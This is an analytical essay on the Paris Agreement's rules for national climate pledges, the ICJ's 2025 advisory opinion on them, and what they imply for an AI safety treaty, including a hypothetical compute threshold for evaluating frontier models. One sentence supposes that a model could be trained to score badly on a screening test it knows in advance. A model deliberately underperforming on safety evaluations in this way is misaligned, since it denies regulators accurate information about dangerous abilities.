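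American negotiators could accept the second sentence of Article 4.2, which requires Parties to pursue domestic measures, partly because they read it as repeating an obligation in the climate convention that the Senate had approved in 1992. AI has no such parent treaty, and its absence would matter most for a similar duty in an AI treaty. After the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion, American lawyers would also have to expect courts to read that duty as binding each Party. An administration that wanted to avoid the Senate might therefore accept a duty to file commitments but resist a duty to pursue domestic measures.

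Substantive rules would be easier to accept if Congress legislated first. Following the Minamata precedent, a president could join a treaty that required safety tests for the largest models if American law already required them. The case for joining this way would be much weaker if the treaty went against the will of Congress. Under State Department guidance, officials are also meant to consider whether an agreement is intended to affect US state laws. If a treaty sought to override state rules on AI, that could be a reason to ask the Senate or Congress.

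Some of the pressure at Paris came from the history of climate talks. AI has no equivalent of the 1992 exchange in which senators were told that any protocol with targets would be sent to them, or of the two decades of argument over a fixed list of developed countries. But in Byrd-Hagel, senators objected to limits that would bind American industry and exempt its competitors, and they would have the same reason to object to a cap on training runs that left out China.

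Most other countries have a single procedure for joining treaties, usually with a vote in parliament, and their governments would have to follow it even for a purely procedural text. At Paris they accepted wording designed partly around the US president's powers. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States would probably have at least as much leverage in an AI negotiation as it had at Paris, and the other Parties would run the same risk that the next US president would withdraw.

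## Rules on what a self-set pledge must contain

The model clause for AI has no rules about what a policy must cover, so a state could meet it, at least on a plain reading, with one line that commits it to nothing. The Paris Agreement has such rules. Article 4.8 requires Parties to supply the information that makes their pledges (NDCs) clear. Article 4.13 requires them to account for those pledges by consistently tracking how their emissions compare with what they pledged.

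The Parties filled in the details of both duties at Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, when they adopted the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), also known as Decision 4/CMA.1. (The CMA is the conference of the Paris Parties.) In 2015 they had agreed only that the information "may include, as appropriate" a short set of items. The 2018 decision replaced "may" with "shall" and gave much more detailed guidance, according to the World Resources Institute's *Technical Details*, an online guide to the Rulebook. The duty applies to each Party's second and later NDCs, while for first NDCs the decision only "strongly encourages" Parties to follow the guidance.

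### The information list

A percentage cut means little unless the pledge states what the cut is measured against. Three countries that each emitted 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2015 could all pledge "a 30 per cent cut by 2035" and have different targets. The first measures the cut against its 2015 emissions, so its target is 70 million tonnes. The second measures it against the emissions its officials project for 2035 without new policies. If they project 180 million tonnes, the target is 126 million, more than the country emitted in 2015. The third promises to cut emissions per unit of economic output, as India did in its first NDC. If its economy doubles, it can emit 140 million tonnes and still meet the target.

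The 2018 list has seven headings.

| Heading | What the Party must give |
|---|---|
| Reference point | The base year or other starting point, the value of the indicator at that point, the target as a number, the data sources, and when the Party may revise these values |
| Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target is for one year or several |
| Scope | A general description of the target, and the sectors and gases it covers |
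| Planning | How the government prepared the NDC, including public participation, national circumstances and the influence of the latest stocktake |
| Method of counting | Assumptions and methods for estimating emissions, including how officials constructed any projection |
| Fairness and ambition | Why the Party considers its NDC fair and ambitious in its circumstances |
| Contribution to the common goal | How the NDC helps to meet the aims of the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement |

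Under these headings, the second country would have to explain how it arrived at 180 million tonnes. The third would have to publish its emissions per unit of output in 2015 and the source of the figure. Outsiders could then work out that the three pledges are very different, without any country having to change its pledge.

### The European Union's 2035 target

The EU's current NDC shows how the list works. EUCLIME (2025), a climate website hosted by the Warsaw School of Economics, gives the EU's target as a 66–72 per cent cut in emissions by 2035 compared with 1990. That covers the most important items on the list, which are the base year, the target year and a numerical target, in this case a range.

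If the EU emitted 100 units in 1990, it would have to emit between 28 and 34 units in 2035. Converting this to tonnes requires the EU's estimate of its 1990 emissions, which the list requires it to provide. The list doesn't forbid a range, but this one is quite wide, since the EU could emit about a fifth more at the weak end than at the strong end.

A reader can also trace the range roughly to the EU's separate goals of a 55 per cent cut by 2030, a 90 per cent cut by 2040 and climate neutrality by 2050. A straight line from the 2030 goal to the 2040 goal passes through 72.5 per cent in 2035, and one from the 2030 goal to neutrality in 2050 passes through 66.25 per cent. So at the weak end of its range, the EU would be cutting more slowly up to 2035 than its 2040 goal implies, and would have to speed up afterwards to meet it. A critic can make this argument only because the EU published a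 base year, an end year and a number.

The requirement to say whether a target covers one year or several also matters. The EU's headline target is for a single year, 2035. A country could meet such a target by cutting steadily from 2031 or by delaying most of the cuts until 2034, and the second path would emit much more greenhouse gas. The Kyoto limits avoided this problem by applying to total emissions over five years.

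Some items don't apply to every pledge. The EU and its member states pursue their target together, so they must name the states taking part and give the terms of their agreement. Japan has nothing to report under that item. The EU can ignore the items meant for countries whose NDCs consist of climate adaptation projects that also reduce emissions.

### The accounting rules

Once a Party has made a pledge with the listed information, the accounting rules govern how it counts its progress. Parties must generally use methods and metrics assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. If those methods can't cover a particular NDC, the Party must describe its own.

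The choice of metric can change a country's total a great deal. Under the Rulebook's reporting rules, Parties count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is its approximate warming effect over 100 years. Over 20 years, the IPCC's figure at the time was 84. A country that emits 10 million tonnes of methane would report 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent using the 100-year figure, or 840 million using the 20-year figure.

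Parties must also use the same definitions, data sources and methods when they carry out an NDC as when they submitted it. Suppose a country pledges to cut emissions by 20 per cent from a 2010 level that it estimates at 100 million tonnes, so its target is 80 million. It emits 86 million in the target year and misses. Its statisticians then find a better method, which raises the 2010 estimate to 110 million and the target to 88 million. If the government still used the old method for the target year, it could report 86 million and claim to have met its pledge. But the better method would probably raise that figure by a similar proportion, to about 95 million, and the country would still have missed. The UNFCCC decision allows technical changes that improve accuracy if the Party reports them openly, but it requires the Party to apply them consistently.

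Other accounting rules affect what a pledge contains. Parties must explain why they have excluded any category of emissions. They are also to "strive" to include every category and, once they have included one, to continue to include it. A country that brings farming into its NDC in 2025 is therefore not supposed to drop it in 2030. The wording of this rule is a little ambiguous, because "strive" might apply only to including categories or also to keeping them.

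### Common time frames

Pledges that end in different years are hard to add up. In the first round of NDCs, the United States set a target for 2025 and the EU set one for 2030. At Katowice the Parties agreed to use common time frames from 2031, but they couldn't agree how long these should be. At Glasgow in 2021 they "encouraged" each Party to submit a target for 2035 in 2025, a target for 2040 in 2030, and so on every five years. *Belem Climate Updates* (2025), published by Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, treats 2031–2035 as the period of the new NDCs, so this schedule seems to have become normal practice even though no Party has to follow it.

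The best evidence on how Parties use the list is the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), in which the convention's secretariat examined 64 NDCs submitted between January 2024 and September 2025. The secretariat found that 91 per cent of these Parties had given the required information, so about six had not. It also used the list as its framework for combining the NDCs, and estimated that together these Parties would emit about 13 billion tonnes in 2035, or 17 per cent less than in 2019. The estimated reduction ranges from 11 to 24 per cent, so even pledges that follow the list leave a lot of uncertainty.

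The list may have improved the NDCs as well as the reporting, since 89 per cent of the 64 Parties had economy-wide targets, up from 81 per cent in their previous NDCs. But the Parties' conference had also called for such targets in 2023, and the two influences are hard to separate. The 64 Parties produced only about 30 per cent of global emissions in 2019, and governments that file early may well be more diligent than the rest.

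### What the rules leave to each Party

Parties must provide the listed information only "as applicable" to their NDCs. This is a little stricter than the 2015 wording, "as appropriate", because anyone can check which items apply once a Party has chosen a kind of pledge, though the Party still makes that choice. Rajamani concludes that the caveat lets Parties determine their own information requirements. The same words appear in the rules on tracking progress.

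A country with a numerical target for its whole economy must provide the most detail. A country that submits a set of policies with no measurable indicator can give "other relevant information" in place of a base-year value. This flexibility adds to the incentive to make vague pledges, because they need fewer supporting facts. Requiring every item from every country, however, would not work for a small island state whose NDC consists mostly of sea defences.

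Each Party also writes its own case for why its NDC is fair. The heading covers how "the Party considers" its NDC to be fair, and there is no agreed formula. A rich country with a small population can truthfully point to its tiny share of world emissions, a populous one to its low emissions per person, and a country that industrialised recently to its small share of past emissions. Rajamani and several colleagues reviewed these passages in 2021, and she reports that Parties used objective indicators selectively to support the account they preferred.

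Under another Rulebook decision, the experts who examine national reports "shall not" make political judgments or review whether an NDC, a Party's domestic actions or its support for other countries is adequate or appropriate. They may check whether the information is clear and consistent. If a Party reports a target of 5 per cent, they can ask why its base-year emissions differ between two tables, but they can't say that 5 per cent is too little. Governments then discuss only whether the Party is carrying out and achieving its NDC. Shmakova also reviewed the stocktake and the compliance committee's rules, and found no process with a mandate to examine the substance of an individual NDC.

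Outsiders can still make the judgment. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, rates national targets, and Rajamani cites its finding that the vast majority of 2035 targets are incompatible with keeping warming to 1.5°C. Such ratings depend on the base years, end dates and methods that governments disclose. But a government can dismiss an outside rating more easily than a finding by reviewers it helped appoint.

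### The dispute over "features"

Some governments want to go further and agree on "features", meaning characteristics that NDCs should have, such as a numerical target. A rule about information applies after a Party has chosen its pledge, while a rule about features would limit what the Party could choose.

The Parties put features on their agenda in 2015 and have never agreed on any. Their 2018 decision merely noted that the Agreement already outlines the features of NDCs, and postponed further discussion until 2024. C2ES (2024), an American climate policy organisation, noted that since 2018 governments had gained experience of writing NDCs, net zero had become a more prominent goal, and the first stocktake had finished. The Parties still did not agree at the 2024 conference in Baku, and postponed the matter again until 2026.

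Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, covered the next round at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. She wrote for Third World Network, which is generally sympathetic to developing countries, and gave much more space to the opponents of new features than to their supporters.

The EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable, with no distinction between developed and developing countries. The Alliance of Small Island States and the group of least developed countries agreed, arguing that because warming was passing 1.5°C, everyone needed to be able to assess each country's emissions cuts.

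China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, answered that the talks should only compile features already found in the Agreement. It called comparison of NDCs "intrusive" and said the existing information list made them transparent enough. It also recalled that developed countries had not made the 25–40 per cent emission cuts by 2020 that the IPCC had indicated. The African Group, the Arab Group, Egypt and India also defended each Party's right to determine its own NDC. They insisted that NDCs are about adaptation and finance as well as emissions, and the African Group considered the provision of support the most important feature.

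Most of the least developed countries are in Africa, so many governments belonged to groups on both sides of the dispute, and it did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

Egypt made the best argument against new features. Its delegate said that Parties could adopt the most complicated features imaginable and "still have no ambition". This is true, because a pledge to cut emissions by 1 per cent is both quantified and comparable. Egypt added that nobody had defined an NDC "aligned" with 1.5°C, and that doing so would require deciding each country's fair share based on its historical responsibility. Supporters of features can reply that a number makes it easier to show that a pledge is weak. This seems to me a good case for numerical targets, but it doesn't answer Egypt's point about fair shares, which is probably the harder problem.

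COP 31 ended on 22 November with no consensus on the features of national pledges, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. After four rounds of informal talks, the two officials chairing them had proposed continuing in 2027. Developed countries wanted to resume in June 2027, but several developing countries refused because they wanted to close the item for good. Under a draft rule of procedure, unfinished items automatically go on the next session's agenda.

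The conference also failed to adopt its main political text, which the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). That failure probably did not cause the one on features, since the talks on features had already stalled by 19 November. The Parties are due to begin reviewing the information list in 2027, so talks on features and on the list may well become entangled.

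### Three tools and their costs

The Paris rules combine three different tools, and governments have been much more willing to accept some of them than others.

| Tool | Example under Paris | Cost in sovereignty | Gain in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to state | Give the base year, end date and gases covered | Low. The government can still pledge anything but loses some room to be vague | Considerable, if the data are good enough for outsiders to convert unlike pledges |
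| Duty to explain | Say why the NDC is fair, or why it leaves out a category of emissions | Low. The government writes its own reasons and risks some embarrassment | Small, because nobody can add up or rank arguments |
| Duty to use a common unit or period | Count methane with the same value as everyone else; end the target in 2035 (encouraged only) | Higher. The government must give up a method or date that it might prefer | Large, because outsiders can compare and add up figures directly |

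Some common rules for pledges restrict governments much more than others. Most governments could accept a standard value for methane, since a country can use it and still pledge whatever it likes. But if every NDC had to contain an absolute limit on emissions, a fast-growing country with a target for emissions per unit of output would have to accept a cap on its total emissions, whatever happened to its economy. That helps to explain why the Parties agreed in 2018 on how to count gases but were still arguing about the features of NDCs eight years later.

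A duty to explain can work well when paired with a default. Under the rule on excluded categories of emissions, a Party may leave out a category but has to say why. A government with no good reason might find it easier to include the category than to defend leaving it out.

For AI, these tools could apply to any heading that a treaty required a national policy to cover. Under a duty to state, the state that wrote only that it "will address risks from AI as appropriate" would have to say which models its policy covers and by what date it will act. It could answer "none" and "no date", but everyone could then see that it had set neither. A treaty with its own "as applicable" clause, however, might let it skip both items because its policy contains no target.

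A common unit would be harder to find for AI than for climate policy. One government might define the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, another by their scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and a third by the developer's revenue. Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a country emits it. AI also has no equivalent of the IPCC methods that governments had used for years before Paris. An AI treaty might therefore have to start by requiring Parties to state and explain their commitments, and leave the common unit until they had some experience with each other's policies.

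## The norm that each new pledge should go further

Rules about information help outsiders see how much a country has pledged, but they don't make the country pledge more next time. Two short provisions of the Paris Agreement deal with increasing pledges over time.

### Articles 4.3 and 4.11

Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the one it replaces and reflect the Party's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and national circumstances. Between filings, Article 4.11 allows a Party to adjust its current NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

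Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each Party should do more than in its last pledge and do the most it can. Some lawyers also read Article 4.11 as implying that a Party should not weaken its pledge, although the article doesn't say so. A country can satisfy one of these norms and break another. For example, if its current nationally determined contribution (NDC) limits emissions to 80 million tonnes in 2030, a new limit of 79 million tonnes for 2035 would go further than the last, but it would not be the most the country can do if deeper cuts were possible.

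| What the country does next | More than last time? | The most it can do? | No going back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges 78 million tonnes for 2035, although it could reach 50 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pledges 80 million tonnes for 2035, because it can do no better | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pledges 85 million tonnes for 2035, because drought has emptied its hydroelectric dams and it can do no better | No | Yes | No |
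| Pledges 60 million tonnes for 2035, its best effort, then weakens this to 70 million after an election | Yes, since 70 is below 80 | No | No |

Under the progression norm, a pledge need only go further than the country's previous one, so a country that began with a weak pledge could satisfy the norm for decades by improving its pledge slightly every five years.

Lawyers disagree about the drought case. Mayer (2024), in *The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, accepts that bad luck can reduce the most a country can do. He notes that Christina Voigt, a law professor in Oslo, has argued that even an economic crisis cannot lower that maximum below the level of the previous NDC. He finds this hard to reconcile with her view that each Party must do as well as it can.

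It is also disputed whether a country can lawfully weaken its NDC after filing it. C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017) argues that it can. Some negotiators had wanted to ban downward revisions, but others feared that a ban would lead governments to offer less initially or to leave the Agreement instead of adjusting their targets, and the ban was not adopted. Bodansky and a former State Department lawyer contributed to the brief, which appeared a month before President Trump announced that the United States would leave. Its conclusion may have suited people who hoped he would weaken the American target and stay.

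Mayer reads Article 4.11 the other way, because it mentions only adjustments that raise ambition. The drafting history seems to me stronger evidence of what Article 4.11 means. But the International Court of Justice has since read "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive, so a government would now find it harder to defend a weaker new NDC.

Progression and highest possible ambition also seem to contradict each other, since a country that is already doing all it can should have nothing left to add. Mayer's answer is to treat highest possible ambition as a level of effort and progression as the result that builds up over time. A country that makes the same strong effort every year will emit less and less. A cold winter might still raise its emissions temporarily, so he would judge progression over several years and against what the country would have emitted without its policies.

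### Highest possible ambition as a legal standard

States have a duty of due diligence on emissions, but the law gives little guidance on how much effort is enough. One approach starts from the temperature goal and calculates each country's fair share of the necessary cuts. But the Paris negotiators considered and rejected a plan to divide a global emissions budget among the Parties. Mayer prefers to start from what each country can do. He argues that this has a better legal basis, because the Parties included "highest possible ambition" in the Agreement but not fair shares.

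Mayer takes "possible" to mean the most that a country can reasonably aim for, given its technology, economy and institutions, since a government also has to pay for hospitals and schools. It is less clear whether public opinion should count as a limit. In 2021 Swiss voters rejected the law behind their government's new climate objectives, and the government dropped the objectives. If political resistance always counted, every government could say that its NDC was the most its voters would accept, and the standard would mean nothing. Mayer would give public acceptance a limited role at most.

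Effort is also difficult to measure. A carbon price is an imperfect indicator because few policies put an explicit price on emissions, and the same price burdens a poor country more than a rich one. Assessors will usually have to look at expected emission cuts instead, which depend partly on things no government controls, such as the price of natural gas.

Mayer avoids these problems by comparing a country's NDC with its own assessment of what it could do. In his hypothetical example, a state called Carbonland has an independent climate committee that recommends a tax of 50 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020, rising by 5 dollars a year. The government agrees, and its first NDC promises a tax of 75 dollars by 2025. It then cuts the annual increase to 1 dollar, so its second NDC promises only 80 dollars by 2030. The committee objects that the country could do even more than the committee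 first recommended.

The second NDC is a progression, because 80 is more than 75. But the original schedule would have reached 100 dollars by 2030, and Carbonland had accepted that this was possible. A court could use that acceptance to conclude that the NDC falls short of the country's highest possible ambition, without forming its own view of climate policy.

Other scholars are less hopeful. Alexander Zahar, another climate lawyer, maintains that whatever ambition a state chooses is by definition its highest possible. Mayer answers that interpreters should prefer a reading that gives a treaty's words some effect. His argument is a good reason to think the phrase means something, but it doesn't show that anyone can apply it. Eckard Rehbinder accepts the phrase as a yardstick for criticising NDCs, though Mayer counts him among those who doubt that courts could enforce it.

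Mayer concedes that his test would miss a country that has always underestimated what it could do. The test also gives governments a reason not to appoint expert committees, because a state that has never assessed its own potential has no assessment to contradict. Governments' own declarations are little help, since Mayer searched NDCs and related national reports in March 2023 and found no Party that had difficulty concluding that its NDC met the standard.

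Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition*, want a stricter test that treats highest possible ambition as a legal requirement and assesses it with legal and scientific indicators. In their view, a Party must consider how well its NDC aligns with the 1.5°C goal and whether it could do more. Mayer agrees that the goal matters because it shows how urgent action is, but denies that it determines what any one country must do.

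A judge could apply Mayer's test fairly easily, but only governments that had contradicted themselves would fail it. Voigt and colleagues' test would reach many more NDCs. But someone would have to decide how much each country is capable of, and governments have not given that job to any body under the Agreement.

### What successive rounds show

The UNFCCC secretariat's 2025 synthesis gives some evidence of progression. The 64 Parties it covered would together emit 6 per cent less in 2035 than their previous NDCs implied for 2030. Combined with the 17 per cent cut from 2019 levels by 2035, this implies that emissions would fall by about 12 per cent between 2019 and 2030. That is just over 1 per cent a year, and emissions would continue to fall at nearly the same pace to 2035. This calculation uses the secretariat's central estimates, which have wide margins, and a group total can conceal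 countries that weakened their pledges.

By the end of 2025, 128 Parties, with about 78 per cent of global emissions, had filed new NDCs, according to UNDP's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action*. UNDP, the UN's development agency, sees a "decisive shift in ambition and quality", but it helped many of these governments write their NDCs and so is not a neutral judge. It found economy-wide targets for 2035 in 75 per cent of them, compared with 89 per cent in the secretariat's smaller, earlier group. The two bodies may have counted differently, but the gap fits the suspicion that early filers are more diligent than the rest.

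A tougher target may also require no new policy. NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies* found 11 countries that were already on course to meet their updated NDCs when they submitted them. Under existing policies, their 2030 emissions were projected to be below both the old target and the new one.

### Brazil's 2020 NDC

In 2015 Brazil pledged to cut its emissions to 37 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, and gave an indicative figure of 43 per cent for 2030. It estimated its 2005 emissions at 2.1 billion tonnes, so the 2030 figure meant a limit of about 1.2 billion.

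On 9 December 2020, the government of President Jair Bolsonaro filed an update that kept both percentages and turned the 2030 figure into a firm commitment. Observatório do Clima (2020), a Brazilian network of environmental groups, explains that a better method of counting emissions from land use had by then raised the estimate of Brazil's 2005 emissions to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same 43 per cent cut now allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030, a third more than before. Keeping the old limit would have required a cut of about 58 per cent.

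The Government of Brazil's *Brazil's Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)* makes the new limit hard to find. It follows the headings of the Rulebook's information list but gives no number under the heading for base-year emissions. Instead, it refers readers to the national inventory and adds that officials may recalculate the figure. When asked how the NDC met Article 4.3, the government compared two targets from its 2015 pledge, writing that 43 per cent by 2030 was "an increase of 6%" over 37 per cent by 2025.

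Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan* put Brazil's 2019 emissions at 1.57 billion tonnes. The 2015 pledge would have required a cut of almost a quarter from that level by 2030, while the 2020 version allowed a slight rise. These figures don't fit well with one argument the government could have made for the new limit, that the better method would also raise Brazil's measured emissions in later years, so the same percentage would take about the same effort.

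Climate Action Tracker's *Climate Target Update Tracker* concluded that Brazil "did not increase ambition" and had broken the requirement of progression. It also noted that Brazil's update dropped earlier targets for ending illegal deforestation and restoring forests.

Six young activists sued in a federal court in São Paulo in 2021 and asked it to annul the NDC. Climate Litigation Database's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others* records that the judge accepted jurisdiction but refused an interim order. At that early stage, the judge could not say that the NDC fell short of the greatest possible ambition. It might have been easier to show that Brazil had gone back, since that takes only a comparison of two numbers. (Greenpeace challenged Mexico's 2020 NDC in court on similar grounds.)

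Brazil took two more updates to return to its original limit, as figures from the Brazilian climate policy institute Talanoa (*Brazilian NDC with corrected targets for 2025 and 2030*, 2023) and the energy research company Enerdata (*Brazil updates its NDC again*) show.

| Filing | Promised cut by 2030, from 2005 | Estimate of 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
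|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 43% | 2.10 | 1.2 |
| December 2020 | 43% | 2.84 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2.56 | 1.3 |
| November 2023 | 53.1% | 2.56 | 1.2 |

Brazil's percentage rose by ten points between 2015 and 2023, but its limit ended up where it had begun. A new government filed the 2023 version, which commits Brazil to a limit in tonnes instead of a percentage. If statisticians revise the 2005 estimate again, the percentage will change, but the revision can't loosen the target in the same way.

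The government settled the lawsuit the same month and promised to set its next target openly, with broad public participation. Brazil filed that target in November 2024. It allows between 850 million and 1.05 billion tonnes in 2035, and Talanoa (2024) notes that Brazil will report its progress against the weaker end. Even that is below the 2030 limit, so this NDC is a progression, although Brazil left the 2030 limit unchanged.

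### A compute threshold that stays still

Brazil's government had to file a new document to weaken its target. An AI pledge could become weaker while nobody changes a word.

Suppose that in 2027 a state promises, in its national frontier-risk policy, to evaluate every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It chooses this threshold because of a particular danger, such as models that can give expert help with making a biological weapon. Training such a model takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027, but as training methods improve, that number falls by two-thirds each year. These figures are invented.

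| Year | Operations needed to train a model with the dangerous ability | Models with that ability | Of these, models above the threshold | Share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2028 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 2029 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2030 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The state keeps its promise every year, and it evaluates more than twice as many models in 2030 as in 2027. But by then 28 models with the dangerous ability fall below the threshold, so the state does not evaluate them. To keep up with the improvement in training, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations by 2030.

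A fixed threshold can be defended because developers usually train their most capable models with the most computing power. It would therefore still catch the newest models, which may have dangers nobody has seen before, and it will cover more models as companies spend more. But it misses models that reproduce a known danger with less computing power, which matters because smaller developers with weaker security can then build them too. A government might reasonably decide to spend most of its testers' time on the newest models, but it should have to state that decision.

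### Which measure, and who would apply it

Only the share of dangerous models that the state evaluates would show the decline. The policy's text would be the same in 2030 as in 2027, the number of evaluations would suggest progress, and the testing budget might too.

That share is hard to calculate because the state knows least about the models it doesn't test. An annual list of models above the threshold would leave out all 28 missing models. The state could ask developers to run a cheap screening test on smaller models and report the scores, but a developer that knew the test in advance could train a model to do badly on it.

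Brazil's 2023 correction suggests another approach, which is to keep the underlying goal fixed and adjust the number used to measure it. The state would promise to evaluate every model with the dangerous ability, and its technical agency would revise the compute threshold each year to match. A government that wanted less work could still narrow the definition of that ability, much as Brazil gained room to emit from a higher baseline. Some AI developers have already weakened their own safety frameworks.

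Independent groups exposed Brazil's change within weeks because anyone could look up both estimates of its 2005 emissions. They would have much less information about AI, because no public inventory lists models by computing power and ability. If an AI treaty also copied the Paris limits on expert review, official reviewers could not say that a threshold had become too high.

Comparing a state with its own assessment, as Mayer does, may therefore be more useful for AI than for climate. It requires only a technical agency that publishes the threshold it thinks necessary, not an agreed world standard. If the agency recommended 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 2030 and the government kept 10²⁶, any journalist or opposition politician could point to the difference. A government could avoid the embarrassment by telling the agency not to publish, unless the treaty required publication.

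## What the World Court said about the limits of discretion

Governments have disagreed since the Paris Agreement about how much freedom a Party has over the content of its NDC. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (the World Court) unanimously rejected the view that the choice is entirely the Party's own. Its conclusion is clear, but some of its reasoning is open to criticism.

### The case and its legal status

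The case began in an environmental law class at the University of the South Pacific. In 2019, 27 students wrote to Pacific island governments, urging them to seek the Court's opinion on climate change. Vanuatu took up the idea, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus, with 132 states as co-sponsors. The Assembly asked the Court what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court received 91 written statements and heard oral statements from 96 states, and its advisory opinion was only the fifth in nearly 80 years to be unanimous.

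China argued that nationally determined action is the principal approach to climate change. The United States argued that the Court should consider this approach reasonable because almost every state had chosen it. Vanuatu and most other participants wanted the Court to find that states have concrete duties to cut emissions.

An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body, and no state has to obey it. *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution*, which concerns a later resolution about the opinion, stresses this point. But the treaty duties that the Court interpreted were already binding, and the judges would presumably read them the same way if one Party sued another. A government that prefers a different reading therefore needs a better argument about the treaty itself.

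### From the duty to file to the content of the plan

The text circulated to governments, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), sets out the argument about NDCs in paragraphs 234 to 254. In paragraphs 235 and 251, the Court classifies the two duties in Article 4.2 as obligations of result and of conduct. It warns earlier, in paragraph 175, that the line between result and conduct is not "impermeable" and that neither type of duty is automatically more demanding.

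In paragraph 236 the Court held that a Party does not comply with Article 4 merely by filing an NDC, because the content also counts. It took this idea from its reading of the 1992 climate convention, which obliges developed countries to adopt national policies that limit emissions. In paragraph 208 the Court had held that these policies must be able to achieve the required goal, so adopting just any policy does not meet the duty.

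The Court acknowledged in paragraph 239 that Article 4.2 lists no requirements for an NDC but does not give Parties unlimited freedom over it. The judges therefore looked for standards in nearby provisions and found most of them in Article 4.3. They read the word "will" in that article as prescriptive (paragraph 240). They held that NDCs must become more demanding over time (paragraph 241) and that a Party does not have complete discretion over what counts as its highest possible ambition (paragraph 242). Each NDC must be capable of making "an adequate contribution" to achieving the temperature goal.

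The Court based this requirement partly on Article 3, under which Parties are to undertake ambitious efforts to achieve the treaty's purpose. It also relied on the customary-law duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Customary law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

Whether a contribution is adequate depends on the temperature goal, and Article 2 gives a range: Parties aim to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In paragraph 224 the Court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal. It relied on two conference decisions, from Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, in which the Parties resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and encouraged each other to align their targets with it. The Vienna Convention on treaties requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between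 the Parties about what a treaty means, and the Court counted these decisions as such agreements.

The Court also quoted the Dubai decision's figures in paragraph 243. To keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut emissions by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030 and by 60 per cent by 2035. The 64 NDCs in the UNFCCC secretariat's 2025 synthesis would together cut emissions by only about 17 per cent by 2035.

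Paragraph 244 contains a weaker argument, that the rules on information and accounting would be meaningless if Parties had unlimited discretion. Even if Parties could choose any target, honest accounts of those targets would still be useful to other governments, which could see how little a Party had offered.

The Court said in paragraphs 245 and 246 that a Party must use due diligence both in writing its NDC and in carrying it out. Because climate change is such a serious threat, this standard is "stringent", and each Party must do its utmost to put forward its highest possible ambition. Under paragraph 247, the requirements vary with a Party's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. In paragraph 249 the Court concluded that the NDCs, taken together, must be capable of achieving the treaty's objectives.

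Paragraph 446 allows for the possibility that "a competent court or tribunal" could order a Party with an inadequate NDC to adopt a better one. Few courts are competent to do this. The World Court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

### A collective standard and individual pledges

A standard for all the NDCs together is hard to apply to any one of them. Suppose three states each emitted 100 units in 2019, and the goal requires their total to fall from 300 to 120 by 2035. They pledge limits of 30, 50 and 80, which total 160. The first two have promised all they can, but the third could have pledged 60.

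The pledges clearly exceed the goal by 40 units, but the total doesn't show that the third state is at fault. If it corrected its pledge to 60, the total would still be 140. The three NDCs together would be inadequate even though each state had done its utmost, and it is not clear that any of them would have broken the treaty.

The Court gave no formula for dividing the effort and left the assessment of particular states to later cases. Rajamani also notes that the Court's lists of relevant factors differ. Paragraph 148 mentions historical emissions, current emissions and capabilities, but paragraph 247 omits the last two. "National circumstances" may cover them, though the difference could matter to a country whose emissions have grown quickly in recent years.

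Both lists come from the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states must act but those with more responsibility and capacity must do more. Article 4.3 mentions this principle alongside progression and highest possible ambition. Rajamani finds it telling that the Court treated the principle only as a reason to vary the standard of diligence, and not as a third requirement for the content of an NDC.

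### Three steps that critics doubt

Rajamani's criticisms deserve particular attention because her client, Vanuatu, got much of what it wanted. She accepts the Court's finding that the treaty limits the content of NDCs and considers its defence of that finding robust, but she objects to some steps in the reasoning.

Rajamani counts nineteen provisions in Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, of which eleven use "shall", three use "should", two use "may" and one uses "can". "Will" occurs three times. Two of those uses are predictions that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries and that more support will allow those countries to be more ambitious. She concludes that the third, in Article 4.3, is also a prediction, which carries a strong expectation of what Parties will do but does not oblige them to do it.

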